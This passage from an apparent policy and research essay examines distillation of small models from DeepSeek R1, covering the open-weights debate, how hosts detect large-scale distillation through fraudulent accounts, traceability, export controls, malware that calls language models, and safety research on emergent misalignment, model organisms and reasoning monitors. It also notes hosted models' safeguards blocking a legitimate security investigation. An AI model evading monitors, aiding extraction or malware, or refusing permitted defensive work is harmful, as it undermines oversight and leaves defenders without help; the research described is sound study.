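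Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He denied that his company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because criminals rarely operate as legitimate businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defense would take years.

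Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open models would increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones, although most of that competition would remain under Amodei's position.

Neither the letter's signatories nor Amodei wants a ban, and both want targeted rules on distillation. They disagree mainly about when to act. The signatories favor protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose "premature restrictions", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Because nobody can recall open weights, waiting for demonstrated harm is riskier with open models than with closed ones. The letter is more persuasive about cyber defense, because safeguards on a host's servers can obstruct defenders as well as attackers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* describes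 how Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because a commercial model's safeguards had blocked its investigation.

Neither proposal would have had much effect on the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. A rule against copying other companies' models would not apply, because R1 is DeepSeek's own. Amodei's testing requirement would exempt less capable models, which in January 2025 would very likely have included a 32-billion-parameter distilled model. A distilled model of the same size in 2027 might be capable enough to require testing, and its developer would have to know that before publishing the weights.

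## What authorities and developers can trace

The sixth step of the proliferation argument is that authorities can hardly trace who holds copies of a small model or what the holders have made from them. A student model can leave traces when its developer trains it or queries its teacher, when someone publishes the weights, and when people use them. Companies that host closed teachers have detected very large-scale copying, and public websites record which models people upload. But training a small student or running one at home is nearly invisible.

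| Point | Who can see it | What they can see | In the case of R1's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The owner of the chips | Chips used, hours, payment | DeepSeek used its own machines |
| Questions to the teacher | The teacher's host | Accounts, prompts, volume | DeepSeek was the host |
| Publication | Everyone | Name, declared base model, downloads | All public |
| Use | Whoever runs the model | Every prompt and answer | Almost nothing, if the user runs it at home |

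### The training run

By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in pre-training, that is about 1,300 chip-hours, or 20 hours on 64 chips. A data center with 100,000 such chips can perform the same number of operations in less than a minute.

Before Trump revoked it, Biden's executive order also required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 64 H100 chips has a rated speed of about 6 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly 1/1,600 of the reporting threshold.

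A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long and who pays. Distillation needs no more chips than thousands of customers already rent to adapt a model to their own documents, process images or run a chatbot. Distillation on written answers is ordinary fine-tuning, and the pattern of computation doesn't show that another model wrote the training text. The cloud company would have to read its customers' data to find out.

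Pre-training is much easier to notice. R1's base model took about 2,000 times as many chip-hours as this fine-tuning run.

### Questions to a closed teacher

A company that hosts a closed model sees every question its customers ask. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

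Any one of the questions could look harmless, since a typical prompt Anthropic describes asks for data analysis with complete reasoning, which a real analyst might also want. The prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

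Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026) covers a later accusation against Alibaba, made in a letter to two senators. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) accused several more companies. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, the report alleged that Moonshot had passed its own customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and then trained on them.

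| Accused company | Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026, on activity from April to June | 28.8 million |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026, on activity from May to July | Over 23 million |

If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to 13 billion tokens, three times as much text as DeepSeek used to train R1's students.

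OpenAI has also accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract its models' capabilities. It made the accusation in a February 2026 memo, which Yusuf Mahmood quotes in written testimony to a House committee. According to an article in Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. More recently, OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports.

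The accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Moonshot has since denied that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's version of the charge "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*).

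All the figures in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and favors tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't check them against its logs. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA gave Anthropic's account some support on 8 September, when they issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies estimated that billions of tokens had been taken from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The agencies may have relied partly on the US developers' own data.

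Large-scale extraction seems well established, but how much it contributed to Chinese models is disputed. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official who calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an anonymous source told Reuters that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because defenses against distillation had improved. If this single account is correct, the defenses work to some extent.

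### What the teacher's host misses

A high volume of queries reveals these campaigns, but training a small student model doesn't require many. The s1-32B model was trained on the best 1,000 of Gemini's answers to about 59,000 questions. Reuters describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. A host would find it hard to tell such projects from ordinary heavy use.

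Developers can also obtain a teacher's answers without querying it. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes purchases of conversations held through legitimate accounts, which the teacher's host has no reason to block.

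An open teacher removes this point of control. Anyone can download R1 and generate training data from it on a rented server, and DeepSeek will never see the questions. The companies in the table mostly make very large models, so their alleged copying of Claude isn't a case of small models spreading. But if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers and somebody else then distills Kimi into a small model, that model can run on a home computer with some of Claude's skill. Anthropic could have detected only the first step, the exchanges with Claude.

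### American bills and orders on distillation

Existing American law fits this conduct poorly. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that prosecutors can rarely use the computer-fraud statute against people abroad, and that a trade-secrets case requires proof that particular answers produced a competitor's abilities. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune in June that export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

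The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026. According to the Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the draft would require officials to name Chinese and Russian organizations that copy American models through "improper" queries. The government would then consider imposing sanctions on them under emergency economic powers or adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

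A milder bipartisan bill followed in October. It would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on countering distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

The executive branch has mostly issued warnings. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) covers the April pledge, and the White House also promised that month to share information with American developers. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations to target China's DeepSeek* describes a cable telling diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had put no company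 on that list over distillation by mid-October. Uren (2026) doubted from the start, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, that the American plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

Chinese regulators discussed the matter with Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

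### The objection to the word "attack"

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks the phrase "distillation attack" will do more harm in the United States than in China. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he accepts that companies should stop customers from extracting reasoning that a model is supposed to hide. But he argues that the wrong in those cases is the hacking, false identities or jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) rather than the distillation, and he would call it "jailbreaking or abuse". Training on another model's answers is standard practice, including at Ai2. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models, and Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

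Lambert also uses an example to show how hard distillation is to define. A developer uses a GPT model to produce training data for a small program that converts PDF files to text. The program converts many documents, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the text. Lambert asks whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT. A vague law could deter universities and small firms from building anything this way, or from using Chinese open models at all. He expects replacing those models would take more than six months, by which time many researchers would have moved to closed platforms.

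His distinction matches what a host can observe. Anthropic found fake accounts and coordinated traffic, but it could not see what anyone trained on the answers. A law against fraudulent access would therefore be easier to enforce than one against distillation. It would not affect ordinary distillation or most small student models, whose makers can use open teachers. Huizenga's draft appears to target improper access, although much depends on what "improper" covers. The two sides disagree more about the name than the technique, since Anthropic's own post calls distillation "widely used and legitimate".

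### Published models and their families

Most open models appear on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model theirs came from. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg used these records in 2025 to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. They found that licenses tend to become more permissive from parent to descendant, often in breach of the parent's terms, and that documentation gets shorter. A restriction in the original developer's license is therefore likely to be missing from the licenses of models a few generations later.

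The trees depend on what people choose to declare. Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues tried to map the same site in 2025 and described most of its models as poorly documented. A developer who distills a model may name the base model but not the teacher, because the form covers only where the weights came from. The models distilled from R1 are unusually easy to trace because DeepSeek put both the teacher and the base family in their names.

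In late January 2025, about a week after the release, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face counted more than 500 models derived from R1. People had downloaded them 2.5 million times, five times as often as R1 itself. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, lists R1 and its students under one name, and downloads under that name had passed 50 million by late 2025. Few Ollama users own a machine that can hold R1, so nearly all of these downloads must have been of students.

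Neither site's download counter measures how many people have a copy. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one company's automated tests can add thousands of downloads. But a single download can supply a whole office, and the counts exclude copies that people pass on by other routes.

Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk found in 2024 that 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99 percent of downloads, while more than 70 percent of models had no downloads. To find out which small models matter, a regulator could start with a few hundred model pages on the site. If a popular model proved dangerous, Hugging Face could remove it and the models that list it as their base within hours, which would stop casual users from finding it. People who already had copies would keep them, as happened with WizardLM-2.

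The sites could also record who downloads a model. Meta asks people for contact details before they download Llama from Hugging Face, whereas anyone can download the models distilled from R1 anonymously. But other users re-upload compressed versions of Llama that people can download without giving details, and someone with bad intentions can give a false name.

### Linking a model to its origin

Statistical tests can uncover a base model that nobody declared. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena published one in 2025 that needs only a model's answers. It gives two models the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token, then does the same with models known to be unrelated. A simplified version of the comparison is

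z = (a − b) / √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / n]

Here a is the rate of agreement between the suspect and the possible parent, b is the highest rate among the unrelated models, and n is the number of prompts. If a is 60 percent, b is 50 percent and n is 1,000, z is about 4.5, far too high to be due to chance. On more than 600 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were descendants.

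When the weights are public, investigators can compare them directly. Sally Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairings of 21 open models in 2025 and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. They also designed a version of the test for weights that someone has rearranged to hide their source.

These tests work best on a single suspected model. Suppose a regulator ran one on two million models, of which 10,000 were derived from a dangerous base model, and the test caught 85 percent of those but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. It would produce 8,500 correct matches and 19,900 false ones.

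A match also identifies the base model but not necessarily the teacher. Comparing weights would show that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B came from Qwen2.5-32B but would find no trace of R1, because R1 contributed only text. To make a teacher traceable, its host can watermark the text by slightly favoring certain words in a pattern that a computer can detect. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the pattern. If the student's weights are open, investigators can find the pattern even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. DeepSeek announced no watermark for R1, and anyone who runs an open teacher can leave the watermark out.

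AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares methods of this kind to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. People can get around them with some effort, but many won't bother. The methods can identify which model someone used, but an investigator still has to find the person.

### Where export controls still work

The United States has never controlled the export of published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that covered certain closed models but excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

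A developer can switch off a hosted model, but nobody could do that to R1's students. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

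Computing power is one such chokepoint. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for certain overseas data centers that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. People who spoke to Reuters said Moonshot could go from a major release every six months to one a year or fewer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing mainly affect the pre-training of flagship models, while measures against distillation affect the later training of intermediate releases.

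The rule may therefore delay new open teachers and new base models, along with the small models built from them a year or two later. It does not affect teachers that are already public, and a fine-tuning run of 1,300 chip-hours is far too small to need overseas data centers on that scale. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some American officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models. Such controls would not affect copies already in other countries.

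### Recorded misuse

Nearly everything known about criminal use of language models comes from companies that host closed ones. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for violating its cyber rules, and could summarize what each had done. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company detected in September 2025. The company's 2026 threat report includes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, according to CyberScoop. RUSI, a British defense research institute, confirms in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that most documented criminal activity has involved closed models.

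The best-known examples of malware that calls a small open model both date from the summer of 2025.

| Name | Model | Where the model ran | How it came to light | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face's hosted service | Ukraine's computer emergency team investigated emails sent to officials | Ukrainian government bodies were targets |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b | A server run through Ollama | The security company ESET found a sample on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files | None known |

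The Ukrainian team attributed LameHug, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used a model that fits on a home computer, but they accessed it by sending requests to Hugging Face. The malware therefore had to carry access keys, which Hugging Face could cancel and investigators could search for in other files. Google later called LameHug the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

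PromptLock, which ESET announced as the first AI-powered ransomware, was a prototype that New York University researchers had uploaded to VirusTotal while testing it. It shows that a 20-billion-parameter model can play a part in a ransomware attack under laboratory conditions, but it isn't evidence that any criminal has used one that way. The model ran on a server the operator controlled, so no outside host could notice the requests or cut them off.

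Criminals have also sold chatbots built on open models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined a service sold under the name WormGPT and concluded that it ran on Mixtral, a French open model somewhat too large to run on one gaming graphics card. None of these cases involved a model distilled from R1.

Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* discusses an intrusion in which a low-skilled attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and claims that the attacker could now do this with Qwen 3.6 hosted locally. This prediction is plausible for simple break-ins, but nobody has published a test of it.

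### What the missing records mean

The number of recorded cases depends on how much misuse there is and on how likely anyone is to notice it. Suppose the records contain 100 cases involving closed models and 2 involving private small ones. If hosts notice one case in five and investigators notice one private case in a hundred, the true totals are 500 and 200. If both kinds were equally likely to be detected, private models would account for only about 2 percent of the misuse. Nobody knows the real rates, so the small number of recorded cases involving private small models isn't enough to show that criminals avoid them.

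The small number of known cases is better evidence that misuse is rare for some kinds of misuse than for others. Malware that calls a model during an attack ends up on victims' machines, where security companies collect it whichever model it uses. These companies look hard for such samples and would gain publicity from finding one, as ESET did. They have found few, which suggests that this kind of attack was rare in 2025. Attackers had little reason to use such malware, since ordinary malware works well and closed models were better at hacking.

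Preparation is harder to trace. When someone uses a small model at home to write fraudulent emails, or to improve malware before sending it, nothing in the finished product identifies the model. The same is true when someone asks it about growing a virus. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of records about how often such use happens. An attack with many victims would be noticed, but investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a model.

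A few private models are visible by accident. In early 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama servers that their owners had left open to the internet. The most common model families on them were Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Such scans show how popular small models are and which ones people run, but not what somebody does with a model on a secured computer.

RUSI considers it unclear how Britain's investigatory powers apply to open models, and wants guidance and working relationships in place before serious criminals routinely use these models. A privately run model leaves a record on the machine that ran it, since the weights take up many gigabytes and some programs save past conversations. If police routinely noted which models they found on seized computers, they would provide the first evidence that didn't depend on a host.

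## How small models help safety research

The open weights that make R1's distilled models hard to trace also let outside researchers examine their internals. Safety researchers have used these and other small open models to study how reasoning models reach their answers and how harmful training changes a model's behavior. Most of this work needs open weights and a model that fits on one or two data-center chips. It seldom needs the newest or most capable small model, so the models already public provide much of the benefit.

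### What researchers can do with weights

A customer of a hosted model sends text and gets text back. Someone who has the weights can also record the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token, and change them to see how the answer changes. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, depends on this access.

Researchers with the weights can also retrain a model as often as they like and keep a copy from every stage. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved copies of open models every five training steps and tested them to find out when harmful fine-tuning spoils a model. They also studied GPT-4o, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate copies, so they could only repeat the training at a slower learning rate and test the result. The earlier experiments on subliminal learning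 and on filtering hazardous text also needed small models that researchers could train many times.

A downloaded model also stays the same. When a company updates or retires a hosted model, nobody outside the company can repeat an old experiment on it.

### Finding the sentences that matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked which sentences in a long chain of reasoning determine the final answer. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. They then cut every attempt off before each sentence in turn and had the model finish it 100 times from that point. Their measure of a sentence's importance is

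importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

A is the final answer when sentence S stays in place, and A′ is the final answer when the model instead writes a sentence T with a different meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the distributions of A and A′ differ.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did the calculations. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. In the thirteenth sentence, it set out a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

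A host could let customers do this part of the experiment, but most companies with closed models hide the full reasoning and don't let anyone restart it midway. The rest of the study required access to the model's internals. Attention heads are the components that select which earlier tokens a model draws on as it writes. Bogdan and colleagues found "receiver heads" that concentrate on the same few sentences, mostly ones that plan or check. Switching off 512 of these heads, out of 1,920 in the model, reduced accuracy on a set of problems from 64 to 28 percent. Switching off 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, reduced it to 37 percent. When only 256 heads were switched off, the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

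### What the experiment costs at two sizes

The resampling experiment covered 20 attempts averaging 144 sentences each, with 100 continuations per sentence, or 288,000 in total. An attempt averages about 4,200 tokens and a continuation is about half that long, so the model has to write roughly 606 million tokens. Each token takes two operations per active parameter. The estimates below assume that an H100 chip sustains 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of its rated speed, and rents for $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for its own chips.

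| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.7 × 10^19 | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| Chip-hours | 47 | 125 |
| Rental cost | about $95 | about $250 |
| H100s needed to hold the weights | 1 | 9 (in practice 16) |
| H100s needed to retrain all the weights | 3 | about 135 |

R1 costs less than three times as much as its student because it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. The estimate probably understates R1's cost, since chips that share a model spend time exchanging data. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, would cost far more, about $2,700 for the same number of tokens.

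The bigger difference is in the hardware a researcher needs to start. One rented chip can run the student, while R1 needs two full servers. The last row assumes that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights and other stored values. Few universities can reserve 135 H100s, and a project usually involves many failed runs before the published one. By contrast, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can judge a model from its reasoning, reports that all its experiments ran on a single A100 or H100.

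LoRA makes large models more practical to fine-tune because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein used it to fine-tune a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Some academic groups can therefore work with large models, but retraining all of a model's weights many times is still practical only with small ones.

### Other work on small reasoning models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for internal features that distillation creates. They found features associated with self-reflection and with checking calculations, and directions in the activations that could push a model toward overthinking or toward quick, incisive answers.

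Several developers hope to catch a model planning something harmful by having a second model read its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tested whether training can make this easier. The researchers retrained all the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of harmful requests. Afterward, two monitor models that read the reasoning and a simple classifier that read the activations were all better at predicting whether the final answer would be safe.

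Research on student models can also help protect teacher models from copying. *Hiding in Plain Sight* used the method from *Thought Anchors* to find influential sentences in reasoning written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A developer could alter these sentences while largely keeping the content and the final answer.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) shows why access to a model's internals matters even when its scores look good. Researchers used reinforcement learning to teach tic-tac-toe to models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and inspected their activations at every checkpoint. The models improved dramatically, but the scores alone could not have revealed that the improvement came from better use of features in the prompt, with no sign of strategic reasoning.

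### Models trained to misbehave

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then expressed a wish to harm people in answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Later that year Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Researchers call such models "model organisms" because, like laboratory mice, they are convenient stand-ins for what the researchers want to understand.

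In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used three model organisms made from Qwen2.5-3B, one for each kind of advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each by how strongly the head pushed the model toward misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three organisms. If the top fives had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been about one in a thousand.

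They then replaced the outputs of each organism's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Organism | Misaligned answers (%) | After replacing top five heads (%) | After replacing random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
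| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers stayed coherent. The result rests on only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three model organisms also started from the same weights, so some overlap in the heads they use is unsurprising. Finding corresponding heads in organisms made from different base models would be stronger evidence.

Because Turner's method takes little compute to repeat, other researchers have found weaknesses in this line of work. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after 40 sound examples and to resist further corruption. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could corrupt the model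 again. Turner's group had also reported a sudden change of direction in the weights as misalignment set in. Rao and colleagues saw this change in the first round of training but not in later ones, so it is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

A badly made model organism can mislead researchers too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes pairs of organisms that display the intended behavior about equally often, but one in each pair has lost much of its ability to hold a conversation. A method for detecting hidden behavior might work on the damaged model only because of the damage.

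### From students to models trained by reinforcement learning

The models distilled from R1 learned to reason by training on text that R1 generated, whereas R1 and most leading reasoning models went through extensive reinforcement learning. If the two kinds of training produce different internal workings, a finding about the distilled models may not help make frontier models safer.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reasoning models with the base models they came from. Four were distilled from R1, four were trained only with reinforcement learning, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. For each pair, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, a classifier reading the reasoning model's activations chose a type of reasoning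 step, such as checking a result, and the researchers shifted the base model's activations toward that type of step. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already reason and lacked only the ability to tell when to use each step.

On average across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76 percent of the gap between base and reasoning model for the models trained only with reinforcement learning, and about 11 percent for the other five. Among models with 32 billion parameters, they closed 68 percent of the gap for the reinforcement-learning model and 20 percent for the model distilled from R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use its existing abilities, while distillation teaches it new ways to reason. They acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could instead mean their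 method works badly on them.

This complicates the earlier evidence that the students mostly learned to use what they already knew. Both findings could be right if a student's knowledge of science comes from pre-training and its reasoning habits come from R1. But *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) suggests that the habits also partly predate distillation. The researchers found neurons that drive reasoning in an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then strengthened the same neurons in R1's student of that size. The student's reasoning improved, even though Venhoff's hybrid for that student had recovered almost nothing.

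The hybrids of QwQ-32B and R1's student both recovered about 20 percent. Developers of frontier models rarely describe their training in full, but many probably combine written examples of reasoning with reinforcement learning, as QwQ's developers did. If so, the students may be better stand-ins for frontier models than the headline difference suggests. The students also seem to be good stand-ins for R1. *ReJump* (2025), which maps how a model moves between lines of reasoning, found that distilled models usually resembled their teachers more than they resembled their base models. In a rougher comparison, QwQ-32B explored, checked and overthought more than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, though the two had different training data.

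There is direct evidence that distilled models can differ from other reasoning models in safety behavior. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* examined requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, depending on how its reasoning goes. R1-Distill-Llama-8B often decided whether to refuse in its first sentence, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite decisions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B responded to the same openings in broadly the same way, so both models may have learned the pattern from R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had reinforcement learning and explicit safety training, decided more gradually. A researcher who had studied only the distilled models might have concluded that reasoning models in general decide at once.

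Monitoring may also look easier in distilled models than it is in others. According to *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), distilled models rely on their written reasoning more than other models do. The researchers suggest this is because they learned from R1's worked procedures and were not later trained to make their reasoning please people. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then do better on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than on a model that does more of its reasoning internally. However, when *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested a classifier of reasoning steps on Gemma and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its accuracy differed by only about five percentage points.

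### From small models to large ones

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the best test of whether model size matters. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each, and compared the results with the same models trained on secure code. Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with both seeds. A researcher who could afford to test only small models would have found little wrong with them and might have declared the training data safe.

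All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and the effect was stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.90 with size). Researchers can therefore detect this problem in small models, but would underestimate how severe it is in larger ones. Part of the effect may be less surprising than it sounds, because the test questions about harm and safety overlap with what models learn from bad medical advice.

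Whether stopping training early prevents misalignment also depends on the training data. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on insecure code, it had learned at least 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared, so the researchers could stop there. With medical advice, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment meant losing more than a tenth of the task.

Some evidence also suggests that methods transfer across model sizes. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models, cites work by Oozeer and colleagues on steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. They found such directions in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for use in much larger ones. Across seven kinds of behavior, including refusal and toxicity, the translated directions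 usually performed within 5 to 10 percent of directions found in the large model itself. This suggests that researchers can develop a remedy with less compute on a small model, if the small model has the problem too.

### Defense and private use

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion is the best-known defensive use of an open model. After hosted models' safeguards blocked its investigation, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents in hours, work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in those records outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run locally before an attack.

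However, GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of a dozen RTX 5090s. The case is therefore evidence for open weights but weak evidence about small models. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether Qwen3.6-27B would be enough for an organization without such hardware, and no published test seems to answer that.

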